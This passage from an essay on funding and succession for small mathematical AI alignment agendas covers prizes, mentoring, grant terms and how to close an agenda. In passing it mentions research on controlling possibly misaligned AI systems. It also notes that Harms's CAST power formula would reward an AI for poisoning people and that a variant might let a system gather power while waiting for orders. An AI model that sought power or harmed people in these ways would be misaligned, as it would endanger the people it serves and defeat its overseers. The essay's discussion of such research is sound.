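One reader of the exercises asked for a list of open problems a newcomer could work on. Kosoy published a similar list that September, when ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to any of eight topics. An entry had to include a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or a surprising definition with many natural properties. Kosoy would choose three finalists for a panel to score, and a finalist needed 12 of 16 points to win.

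She ran the prize mainly to find people to hire. She offered to comment on proposals but promised no mentoring, since she wanted people who could work with little guidance. Entrants had a year, and the only entry wasn't good enough to win.

The prize probably took little of Kosoy's time, and ALTER kept the money. The prize failed because hardly anyone knew the theory well enough to prove a hard theorem about it, and few people will spend months learning a theory for a chance of payment. The entry was presumably by Lorxus, whose submission appears on the Alignment Forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. Lorxus had recently written *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page explanation of the theory. In a later comment on it, Lorxus doubted that more explanation along the same lines made sense, because the foundations had changed so much.

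Explanations of a theory go out of date while the theory is still being developed. The 2020 posts on infra-Bayesianism did, and Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* then replaced them as the recommended introduction. A funder should therefore pay first for an explanation of the parts that have stopped changing.

Other alignment prizes had more entries. The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, the forum that hosted many of them. The organisers' time was one of the bottlenecks. A later prize for ideas about getting AI systems to reveal what they know drew 197 entries and paid 32 winners a total of $274,000, an average of about $8,600. Newcomers find many modest awards more attractive than one large award with a high threshold.

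Kosoy has said that without the AI Alignment Prize she would probably not have written her original essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it much later, because she is reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Paying a lead to write such an essay may be a better use of prize money than paying strangers to prove theorems.

### Lectures, and what they leave out

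Kosoy's 2024 lectures probably took the least extra work of any addition to the record, because she was already teaching a group in MATS, the mentorship programme. Someone recorded her, and Ogren edited the videos. She apologises for the sound in *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, but the playlist covers about two dozen topics, including compositionality, one of the areas her recent papers don't develop. It leaves out infra-Bayesian physicalism and metacognitive agents, which reason about their own reasoning, although an older recorded talk covers metacognitive agents.

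Gergely Szücs and Alex Flint later organised a course on the background mathematics, with homework and lecture notes. Szücs taught it for four hours a week over six weeks, so Kosoy didn't have to teach it herself. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with her for two years, according to *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*. When Kosoy posted the recordings in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, someone replied that there were no plans to repeat the course.

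This material teaches the established theory much better than it teaches someone how to choose the next problem. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explained how she chooses problems. She starts with an informal worry about AI and looks for the simplest nontrivial mathematical model of it, meaning one that lets her prove results that don't follow easily from the definitions. She then drops the simplifying assumptions one at a time. If the model leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original worry, she changes the model.

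A successor could learn that method from a page of text, but applying it requires knowing which conclusions make no sense. Worked examples would help, especially of models that Kosoy tried and rejected, but there doesn't seem to be a public list of these. The closest thing in the three programmes is Harms's account of what went wrong with CAST.

Some of Kosoy's ideas are public but hard to find because she posted them as comments. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, by one of her MATS scholars, proves claims she had made in a comment. Other ideas existed only in her notes. She said in the 2022 interview that she had sketched an interpretation of quantum mechanics but hadn't worked out enough detail to be fully confident. Szücs published a version about two years later. If Kosoy had stopped working before then, a few minutes of that interview might have been the only public record of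 the idea.

Machine-checked proofs could preserve part of the theory more exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every definition and step is explicit, so a successor wouldn't have to guess what obsolete notation meant or whether a sketched proof worked. There don't seem to be any machine-checked proofs for infra-Bayesianism. AI models could probably do much of the translation into Lean now, but the lead or a close colleague would have to confirm that the definitions mean what they should. Even then, a checked proof doesn't establish that a definition is useful, and a proof assistant would have accepted Harms's formula for power even though the formula rewards poisoning.

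### Do lead researchers stack?

Even a complete record helps only if someone wants to use it. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that such people are rare because alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research goes off in a new direction. He thought that Wentworth's arrival hadn't sped up Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two earlier leaders in the field, and that Kosoy's work didn't overlap with that of any of the three.

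Soares acknowledged that a lead sometimes finds one or two people who see things similarly enough to help, and gave Appel and Kosoy as his example. He guessed that a lead with such partners and good administrative support might work about twice as fast. He had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction together, but had failed.

He explained why this worried him with a toy model in which every lead's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. Adding leads with their own approaches then wouldn't bring the solution any sooner, because the first lead would still finish first.

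Soares noted that real approaches would take different amounts of time, so extra leads should help somewhat. How much they help depends on how those times vary. If an approach is equally likely to take any length of time between 20 and 40 years, one lead takes 30 years on average. The fastest of four leads who start together takes 24 years on average. If a good assistant doubled one lead's speed, that lead would take 15 years on average, so the assistant would save more time than three extra leads.

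If each approach has only a 20% chance of ever working, four leads pursuing independent approaches have a 59% chance that at least one succeeds, while one lead with an assistant still has a 20% chance. A funder who thinks most approaches are wrong should therefore pay for new ones, even if each depends on one person. Soares also considered the pattern healthy, because he thought fields often grow when individuals go in different directions and later generations follow whoever found something good.

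One reader replied that several explorers should cover a large space faster than one until their ideas start to overlap, and guessed that alignment was far from that point. Another thought that pioneers slow a field down. In this reader's experience, young researchers join a pioneer and add details for 20 or 30 years before anyone seriously criticises the original vision or combines it with another. This account fits the finding by Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders enter some subfields only after a star scientist dies, and it suggests that training a loyal successor could prolong a mistake.

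The three programmes give mixed evidence on stacking. Appel originally planned only a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts, but the mathematics failed in the details. Kosoy then found the version that became infra-Bayesianism, and the two spent five months developing it. Wentworth estimates that Lorell triples his output, which is higher than Soares's figure. Cullen and colleagues took Thornley's idea from small grids to language models. In each case, the second person added skill or persistence to the lead's vision, as Soares said could happen.

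Soares's argument is about speed, but a funder worried about relying on one person cares about what happens after the lead leaves. An assistant who doubles the lead's output may be unable to do anything alone, and anyone able to lead the work probably already has a vision of their own. If Soares is right, the most promising successors are people still forming their views, and they need years of contact with the lead.

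### Finding and training a successor

Kosoy has looked for such people repeatedly. Her first public attempt was *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, made when she was still the only person working on the agenda. She set aside about four hours a week, which comes to about 70 hours if the arrangement lasted four months. Sixteen people got in touch and she accepted three, but each dropped out within a few months. She didn't know whether she had mentored them badly, chosen the wrong people, had no suitable applicants or been unlucky.

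MATS worked better. Kosoy wrote in *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023) that one scholar from her Winter 2022 group had since taken a long-term position on the agenda. That scholar may have been Szücs, who also wrote up the quantum mechanics result. Several of the result's core ideas were Kosoy's, but writing it up still makes him a more plausible successor than Arb's list of outputs suggested.

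Projects in the programme also add to the written record. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, written by a MATS scholar, turns one of Kosoy's drafts into a description of a possible research direction. This is a good use of a beginner's time, because the write-up remains even if the beginner leaves alignment. But Kosoy supplied the idea, so the post isn't evidence that its author could find the next one.

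Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*, proposed a similar programme. Two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, would receive a stipend for three months, have weekly video calls with her and meet for a two-week workshop. Applicants would first have to pass a mathematics test. Most projects would involve explaining one of her existing ideas more rigorously, and the best participants would become candidates for further grants or jobs. She cancelled the programme for lack of money. She had also planned internships in Israel, but postponed them indefinitely in 2023 because of the war.

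The times for a hired colleague and a doctoral student in this table are judgements. The rest comes from Kosoy's attempts.

| Route | Time | Main cost | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired colleague | A year or more to become independent | About $200,000 a year, judging by CORAL's spending | Appel and Pathak have each proved new results with Kosoy |
| Doctoral student | Four to six years | Supervision, and a stipend that a university may pay | No clear successor yet |
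| MATS | A few months, then a longer trial | Teaching and project supervision | One person took a long-term position |
| Remote mentoring | Several months | Four hours a week | Three started and none stayed |
| Kosoy's own programme | Three months | Stipends, travel and weekly calls | Cancelled before it began |
| ALTER prize | One year | Up to $50,000 | One entry and no winner |

Hiring a colleague gives the funder the best evidence about whether someone else could continue the agenda, because the colleague works on it for years alongside people who can judge the work. The salary has to compete with other jobs, and AI companies can pay far more than the US academic salaries Kosoy used as her reference point in *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (2022). Doctoral students cost less, but of the leads discussed here, only Nayebi clearly had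 a university job that might let him supervise them. Dovetail's fellowships might also reach the right people, though there doesn't seem to be a public record of one producing a successor for any of these agendas.

Dividing the work so that newcomers don't need all of the theory also helps. When Timaeus advertised for researchers and engineers in spring 2026, it expected some familiarity with its research but no in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory, the mathematics behind it. This makes recruiting much easier, but it protects the experimental part of an agenda more than the theory, as with POST.

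### The Moonshot Alignment Program

Attracting applicants is easier than turning them into researchers. In 2025, the group AI Plans announced a programme in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*. Its tracks included mathematical theories of agents and brain-inspired designs, and Demski was one of the mentors. It drew 298 applicants, about half with doctorates, but only about 15 people took part.

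*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) is the organiser's account of what went wrong. The team had promised the first 300 applicants personal feedback, which meant giving it to all 298. The organiser had expected to delegate this, but nobody else had all the technical knowledge, judgement, communication skills and free time it required. At 15 minutes per application, the feedback would take about 75 hours, almost two working weeks. A colleague also built software to rank the applicants, but fixing it took several days, longer than ranking them by hand would have taken.

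The research guides caused more delay. Each track needed a guide that would prepare a capable newcomer to do research. The organiser had assumed that a high-level guide would be fairly easy to write, but even the more technical members of the team found it very hard, because they first had to learn a lot of mathematics and read a lot of research. The programme started two weeks late and in some disorder.

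Next time, the organiser plans to start with a reading list and links to existing material, including Appel's exercises. This seems sensible, because strangers found the exercises useful three years after Appel published them, and nobody running a five-week course could have written an equivalent in time. A funder who wants fellowships to produce successors should therefore pay for the teaching material well before the first fellow arrives.

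About 150 of the 298 applicants had doctorates, so a shortage of interested people with research training is unlikely to be the main problem, though the applicants may not all have wanted to work on the same agenda. The harder task is to find the few who will still be working on the theory after six months.

### Could AI systems carry on the work?

The technical part of a successor's job has become easier to hand to an AI system, which can read everything a lead has published in minutes and doesn't need a visa or a career plan. GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's bounds, so an AI system could probably settle some of the open conjectures in a small alignment agenda after its lead has gone.

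But Kosoy and Pathak had chosen that problem themselves. Leads like Kosoy and Wentworth spend much of their time deciding which definition to try next and whether a result means anything. One improved bound is no evidence that AI models can also make those judgments.

Someone would still have to judge what AI systems produced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that conceptual alignment work is harder to evaluate than experimental work, because experiments and formal checks settle less of it. Wentworth expects human understanding to stay the main bottleneck for a similar reason. An AI system could write a hundred plausible extensions of natural latents in a day, but if Wentworth and Lorell had both left, nobody might be able to tell which few were worth reading. The most useful person to keep may therefore be a good judge of the theory who has few original ideas, and such a person is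 much easier to find than a researcher as original as Wentworth.

Before the lead leaves, a funder can test how much of the lead's work AI systems could take over. The funder gives a model everything the lead had published up to a year ago and asks it for ten research problems. These are mixed with ten that the lead has worked on since, rewritten in the same style, and a knowledgeable colleague ranks all twenty. If the model's problems rank about as high as the lead's, less of the work would stop without the lead than the number of contributors suggests. The test would take a few hours of the colleague's time. The model's training data must not include the past year's work, or the model could repeat the lead's problems.

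The prospect of help from AI systems is also a reason for a lead to write down precise conjectures first, each with a paragraph on why it matters and what the lead has already tried. An AI system could work on such a conjecture after the lead has gone, but not on a vague research direction.

### A second researcher or a year of writing

Suppose a funder has $200,000 to protect the example agenda from earlier, where a year's work is worth $1 million, or $600,000 after costs. The lead works alone and has a 15% chance of leaving each year, in which case 80% of the work would be lost. The money could pay for a second researcher for a year or for a skilled writer to produce a course, exercises and a list of open problems.

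Both remedies take some of the lead's time. Four hours a week with the researcher is a tenth of the lead's working time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 to the funder. We assume the writer needs half as much time.

The hire has a one in four chance of becoming someone who could and would continue the agenda, a generous estimate given Kosoy's experience. If that happens, the share of the work that would stop falls from 80% to 30%, so the expected reduction is 12.5 percentage points. The written course lowers the share by 10 points by making it somewhat more likely that a stranger will continue the work. Both remedies take a year to have any effect.

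Departures after the first year leave an average of about a quarter of a year's work undone over three years, and about 3.6 years' work over ten. The loss avoided is each of those figures multiplied by $600,000 and by the reduction in the share.

| | Second researcher | Year of writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of the lead's time | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of work that would stop | 80% → 67.5% | 80% → 70% |
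| Loss avoided over three years | $19,000 | $15,000 |
| Loss avoided over ten years | $270,000 | $220,000 |

Judged only as protection against the agenda ending, the hire and the course each use far more of the lead's time over three years than they save on average. The hire is certain to take a tenth of a year of the lead's work and saves about a thirtieth of a year on average. A more valuable agenda wouldn't change this, because the lead's time would become more valuable too. Over ten years, each remedy saves nearly as much time as it uses, but only if the hire stays and the course doesn't go out of date.

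The second researcher would also do research. To justify the cost over three years, the hire would have to add about $280,000 worth of work in the first year, or 28% of what the lead produces. That is well below Soares's estimate of how much good support can help. A contribution of that size is plausible for someone like Appel or Lorell, but very unlikely for someone who leaves after four months. The year of writing would have to bring in about $235,000 of value through new recruits or donors, and nothing in the infra-Bayesian record suggests it would do so that quickly. So the researcher is the better choice if the funder has found a strong candidate, mainly because of the research they will do.

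Without such a candidate, the funder could spend far less. Suppose the lead takes one week to record lectures and list the open conjectures and failed attempts, and the funder pays an editor $10,000. Including the lead's time, the total cost is about $30,000. If this lowers the share that would stop by only 5 percentage points, it avoids a loss of about $19,000 over three years and $150,000 over ten. The spending breaks even after about four years, partly because the record is ready within weeks and helps even if the lead leaves in the first year.

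## Grant terms, and what to do when a lead leaves

A lead can easily put off a week of recording lectures and listing open problems, and nobody can make them do it after they resign. A funder has the most influence before signing the grant agreement, when it can ask for a written record, name a second researcher and settle what happens if the lead leaves.

### Who pays for theory in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, in July 2025. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants, total funding had reached £27 million, or £450,000 a project on average. The programme received more than 800 proposals, and 101 reached the final stage, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

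Some of the money went to theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of rules and information to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak won a grant for economic theory about people working with AI systems that may be misaligned (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). CIFAR (2026), one of the Canadian partners, backs a project on game-theoretic safety guarantees. These are mostly established academics bringing tools from another field, and none of the projects AISI highlighted is a one- or two-person programme like Kosoy's or Wentworth's.

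Such programmes could still apply. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiments, or between a large team and a single researcher. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and usually lasted 6 to 24 months. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for research on how training shapes the way a model generalises. Kosoy's work on compositional learning fits this well, since she hopes it will explain why deep learning generalises as it does. The fit with infra-Bayesianism is less obvious.

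The payment terms would be hard on a very small group. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a group that spends $400,000 a year would have to find about $33,000 each month before getting it back. The lead applicant also needs an employment contract with the host for the whole grant, which rules out most doctoral students. (Kosoy is one, but might qualify through her job at ALTER.)

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect a new round that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. A researcher whose six-month grant began in February would have learned this at about the time the grant ended.

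Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a wider picture. These are the private sources most relevant to a small theoretical agenda.

| Source | Expected giving in 2026 | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Usually finds its own grantees |
| SFF | $64 million | One main round a year, with faster grants in between |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Pools several donors' money and takes applications all year |
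| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Typically gives $10,000–150,000, including to individuals |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | At least $200,000 | Grants and prizes for work on corrigibility |
| ILIAD | Not published | Foundational research, including by people outside universities |

Max Harms manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, whose first round drew more than 100 applicants. That is encouraging, because in October 2025 he had said that effectively nobody worked on corrigibility full time. Eight applicants shared $132,000. The average grant of $16,500 would cover about a month of one researcher's costs at CORAL, so the grants don't show that anyone has taken up the subject for good. Having a lead hand out the money may bring people into the field, but someone who thinks Harms's CAST agenda is a mistake might hesitate to apply, much as outsiders in biology kept away from a star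 scientist's subject.

### Different funders, same donors

Two funders of these agendas have stopped supporting them since the summer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported both CORAL and natural abstractions, closed in August because its managers were stepping back. According to Manifund, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for Wentworth on 3 October because it objected to public statements he had made. It had already paid him a smaller, faster grant.

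The natural abstractions agenda lost both its funders within about two months, for unrelated reasons. Wentworth may well have other income, but any colleague who relied on the SFF grant would have lost that money too, even though SFF said it objected to his public statements and not to the research.

An agenda with several funders can still depend on very few donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn in funding SFF's main round. Moskovitz accounts for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in that round, and both men contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. A lead with grants from all three organisations could lose most of their income if Moskovitz changed his mind about mathematical alignment research.

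The earlier arithmetic for two colleagues on one grant also applies to whole agendas that share a donor. Kosoy and Pathak thank Coefficient Giving as a funder in their October 2026 paper. Coefficient Giving is also the only current funder of Resolution, which hopes to raise money from others later.

A funder needs a larger reserve if the agendas it supports share a main donor. Suppose it supports five agendas, each spending $400,000 a year, and wants to be able to keep any of them going for six months if that agenda's main donor withdraws. If the five have different donors, a reserve of $200,000 will usually be enough, because two are unlikely to need it at once. If they share a donor, the funder needs $1 million to cover all five. To find out which is the case, it has to ask grantees who ultimately provides their money, not just whose name is on the grant letter.

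Funders can lose leads too. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start an alignment nonprofit. Others from AISI's alignment team joined him at what is now Resolution. That team had offered Alignment Project grantees an expert to discuss ideas with throughout their projects. No public evidence shows that the departures caused AISI to drop the summer round, but a lead counting on a renewal should find out how many people at the funder understand the work.

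### Length, notice and money for explanation

Longer grants give the lead researcher time to train a successor. That may take about three years, and the Alignment Project's grants usually last two at most. But a funder who promises four years may spend two of them paying for an idea that has failed. Resolution's grant is a possible compromise. It guarantees $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. With a smaller grant, a funder could guarantee two years and add two more if someone besides the lead produces a new result. The lead would then have a reason to exaggerate a colleague's share of the work, so the funder should talk to the colleague.

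A promise of early notice about renewal is cheaper. SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April and the recommendations came out on 30 September. A lead who learned in April that their grant would not be renewed after July could have gone two months without pay, even if SFF then recommended funding them. Six months' notice would roughly cover a round of that length. This is still better than telling the lead in the last week, even though the funder would have to decide whether to renew a two-year grant after 18 months, with less evidence, and a lead who got bad news might spend the rest of the grant looking for a job.

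A budget line for explaining the theory can be small. The $10,000 editor in the earlier example would take 2.5% of a $400,000 budget. The Alignment Project pays the salaries of students and postdocs who work on a project but doesn't pay for training, because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. This is reasonable for a six-month experiment, but when only two people understand a theory, a third person's first job is to learn it, and the funder should state in the grant that this counts as work. The main drawback of a budget line for explanation is that a lead may feel obliged to spend it while the theory is still changing, so the funder should let it roll over from year to year.

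### If the lead steps back, or moves

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a procedure for replacing a principal investigator, the person who leads a project. Under NIH's *Prior Approval Requirements*, the host institution must ask the agency's permission if the investigator withdraws, is away for three months or more, or cuts their time on the project by at least a quarter. Cuts are cumulative, so an investigator who goes from 40% of full time to 35% doesn't trigger the rule, but a later drop to 30% does.

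The host can then propose a replacement, with a scientific justification and any changes to the aims and budget. If NIH accepts none of the people the host proposes, it may suspend or end the grant. The host can also ask to close the project if it decides that no suitable arrangement exists.

The rule about working time is worth copying because leads often leave gradually. If Thornley spent more and more of his time on risk-averse AI systems, a funder with such a clause would hear about it before the work on POST had stopped. The rule covers only people whom NIH names in the award, which is a reason to name a second investigator, so that the funder also hears if that person leaves. Because naming someone can be a formality, a funder could ask the second investigator to write part of the application alone.

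Another NIH rule, which requires permission to change a project's aims, would be damaging here. Harms abandoned his formula, and Wentworth moved on from natural latents, both because of what they had learned. A theorist should be free to change direction and tell the funder afterwards.

Penalties can also give leads a reason to keep quiet about plans to leave. If an Alignment Project grantee can't finish, AISI holds a formal review and may end the funding or ask for some of it back, unless the grantee has valid reasons. Those terms are understandable for public money, but a private funder could instead promise three months' pay to any lead who gives notice and completes a handover. That would be $50,000 for someone who costs $200,000 a year.

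Grants need a different clause for leads who change employers but continue the research. The Alignment Project ends its agreement if the applicant moves to another university. Hosts of European Research Council grants, by contrast, promise to let a grant move if the investigator asks and the project's aims are still achievable. Under Science Europe's *Money follows Researcher*, researchers can take part of a national grant to another country. However, UKRI's *Transferring your research grant to another country* requires the move to happen at least six months before the grant ends, so a six-month project could never qualify.

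Portability suits a lead in a temporary job, as Thornley was at MIT. But a host that expects to lose the money along with the lead has little reason to develop anybody else, and colleagues who stay behind may lose their pay. Kosoy's personal grants from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund were an extreme case of portability. As a compromise, a funder can let the lead's share of the grant move while the colleague's share stays with the colleague.

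### Choosing a host

The best host for a fragile agenda already has the files and can employ a successor as soon as the lead leaves. For independent researchers, the Alignment Project may find a host to administer the grant. Its agreement leaves intellectual property with the recipient and gives the funders a free licence that they can pass on to others. The licence might allow a successor to use unfinished code, but it doesn't help if the only copy is on the lead's laptop. The host should therefore keep a shared folder of drafts, code and notes, and somebody should check a few times a year that it's current.

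When it launched, Resolution noted that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. It now hires theorists, pays well above usual nonprofit rates and has a small budget for external research, so it is a plausible home for a successor. But it will hire for its own projects, and its salaries may draw leads away from small agendas. An agenda that moved there would also depend on Resolution's single funder.

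### The first nine months after a departure

This timetable assumes that the lead is willing to help. The dates are judgements.

| When | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–2 | Hold a recorded exit interview |
| Weeks 3–6 | Write a list of live problems and abandoned attempts |
| Weeks 7–8 | Release drafts and code |
| Months 3–8 | Pay a willing successor to try one problem |
| Month 9 | Decide whether to continue, pause or close |

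A colleague or an informed critic should do the exit interview, since a grants officer won't know when an answer is incomplete. It should cover what the lead would have done next month and what they expected to find, which published result they trust least, and who has asked them the best questions. The last answer may identify a successor nobody had considered. If a lead dies or falls seriously ill, there will be no interview, so a funder should also ask these questions once a year. The Alignment Project typically has monthly calls with its grantees, and could use one of them for this.

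Each entry in the list of problems needs only a few lines. One from CAST might read: "We tried deleting the subtracted term from the power formula, which removes the reward for poisoning people. We dropped this because the system might gather power while it waits for a clearer order. We know of no repair." An entry like this could save a successor weeks. The lead should also mark which problems they consider important, because a newcomer can't tell from the list.

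Releasing everything is usually right, but co-authors have to agree, and some leads, including Wentworth, have held back results that might be dangerous. The lead can leave such results with a trusted person who knows whom to show them to. AI models can quickly turn rough notes into readable drafts. The lead should check these drafts before losing interest, because a plausible error in a theory nobody else understands could go unnoticed for years.

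The successor's grant can be short, perhaps six months and $100,000, and can pay the old lead for a few hours a month. When Irving left AISI, he similarly stayed on as an adviser, and he publicly invited people to apply for his job. A quick decision matters because a capable colleague will soon get other offers. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, takes 12 days on average to decide on grants of up to $200,000 for people switching to the field full time.

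The successor should pick the problem. If the old lead picks it, the funder learns only that the successor can follow instructions. The funder should also judge the successor afresh. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can doesn't carry over its good opinion of the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it and has a similar remit but a new team.

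By the ninth month, the funder should have enough information to decide whether to continue, pause or close the agenda. It should continue the agenda if the successor has found something new, or has failed in an instructive way and wants to go on. If the idea still looks sound but nobody suitable wants it, the funder can pause the agenda, which requires little more than keeping the files online and naming someone to answer questions. If the central idea has failed, or the money would clearly do more elsewhere, the funder should close the agenda. The funder should set the decision date in advance, because an agenda usually closes by default when the funder never decides.

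### The case for letting a line end

A successor may agree to continue an agenda for the money, without believing that it will help to align anything. In a mathematical programme this can go on for a long time, because the successor proves correct theorems, reviewers accept them, and the one person who could have said that they were irrelevant to alignment has left. Closing the agenda would be cheaper and more honest than continuing it this way.

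A funder should compare a grant to a successor with the best proposal they would otherwise reject, because there are always other uses for the money. AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted. A $100,000 grant to a successor would pay for six grants of the average size in the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round. The money could also start something new. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that $143,000 in small grants got Timaeus started in 2023, three years before it merged into Resolution. Manifund is describing its best success, so a typical new project will do far worse.

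An agenda's written work can still be useful after the agenda closes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule, published in 1993, was available when researchers developing infra-Bayesianism needed an equivalent one almost three decades later. This is a favourable example, since nobody counts the papers that no one reopened. Still, keeping a good record costs little. If the record costs $30,000 and there is a 10% chance that someone will resume the work, it pays for itself as long as it saves that person more than $300,000 worth of effort.

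The best argument against closing is that a pause is hard to reverse. Colleagues find other jobs and forget details, and if the shortest AI forecasts are right, there may be no later decade to resume the work. AI models weaken this argument somewhat because they make it much quicker to learn from old records, though they can't recover what nobody wrote down.

### How Coordinal closed

Coordinal Research was a small venture that tried to automate AI safety experiments. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and the system would set up a computer, write the code, run it and return a report. The founder stopped in 2026, after about a year and a half, and published a detailed account of why.

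Coordinal had raised $125,000. The founder wrote that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest can't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. The founder split from one partner in October 2025 and another in January 2026, then made a last push to improve the system's benchmark results and its app. The system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, nearly tripled in a month, at a cost of about $30,000, but a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. By then burned out, the founder decided to continue only with new funding. In April, Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience.

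Somebody with the same idea could learn from the account what not to repeat. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had overtaken much of what Coordinal built, and newer models soon matched Coordinal's test results, so a successor shouldn't rebuild that work. The founder also regretted not showing measurable results six to ten months earlier. The code still exists and the company is dormant, so the founder or someone else could resume the work.

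This is one person's account, and a funder might explain the rejection differently. Also, Coordinal built software, where a failed demonstration is easy to recognise, whereas a theorist would find it harder to say what had failed. But in both kinds of work, as the founder learned, a grant too small for the job can do harm by keeping people trying without letting them succeed. A six-month successor grant should therefore fund one problem that a person could plausibly finish in that time, rather than "continuing the agenda".

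### Telling a good ending from neglect

When an agenda ends well, its funder can say who decided to stop, when and why. The reason should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "we couldn't find an algorithm fast enough to use" rather than "priorities changed". Anybody who might have continued the work should have received a real offer, with a salary and a date. A funder can test the record by giving it to a mathematician or programmer from outside the agenda and asking them a day later why the work stopped and what they would try first.

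The Long-Term Future Fund ended well by most of these standards. *Closing the LTFF* explains that donors had trusted the fund's managers personally, so when the managers stepped back, they thought it right to close the fund instead of handing it to strangers. They also decided how to use the remaining $3.7 million, most of which is going to people who had already applied.

When an agenda ends through neglect, there is usually no decision to examine. A grant runs out, an email goes unanswered, and the lead takes another job, while the web page still describes the research as active. Kosoy's unsuccessful request for a third researcher received no comments. Donors may have read it and had good reasons to say no, or they may never have seen it, and she couldn't tell which. AISI gives no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, which is understandable with more than 700 of them. But a funder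 who turns down the only person working on an agenda can at least send two sentences of explanation.
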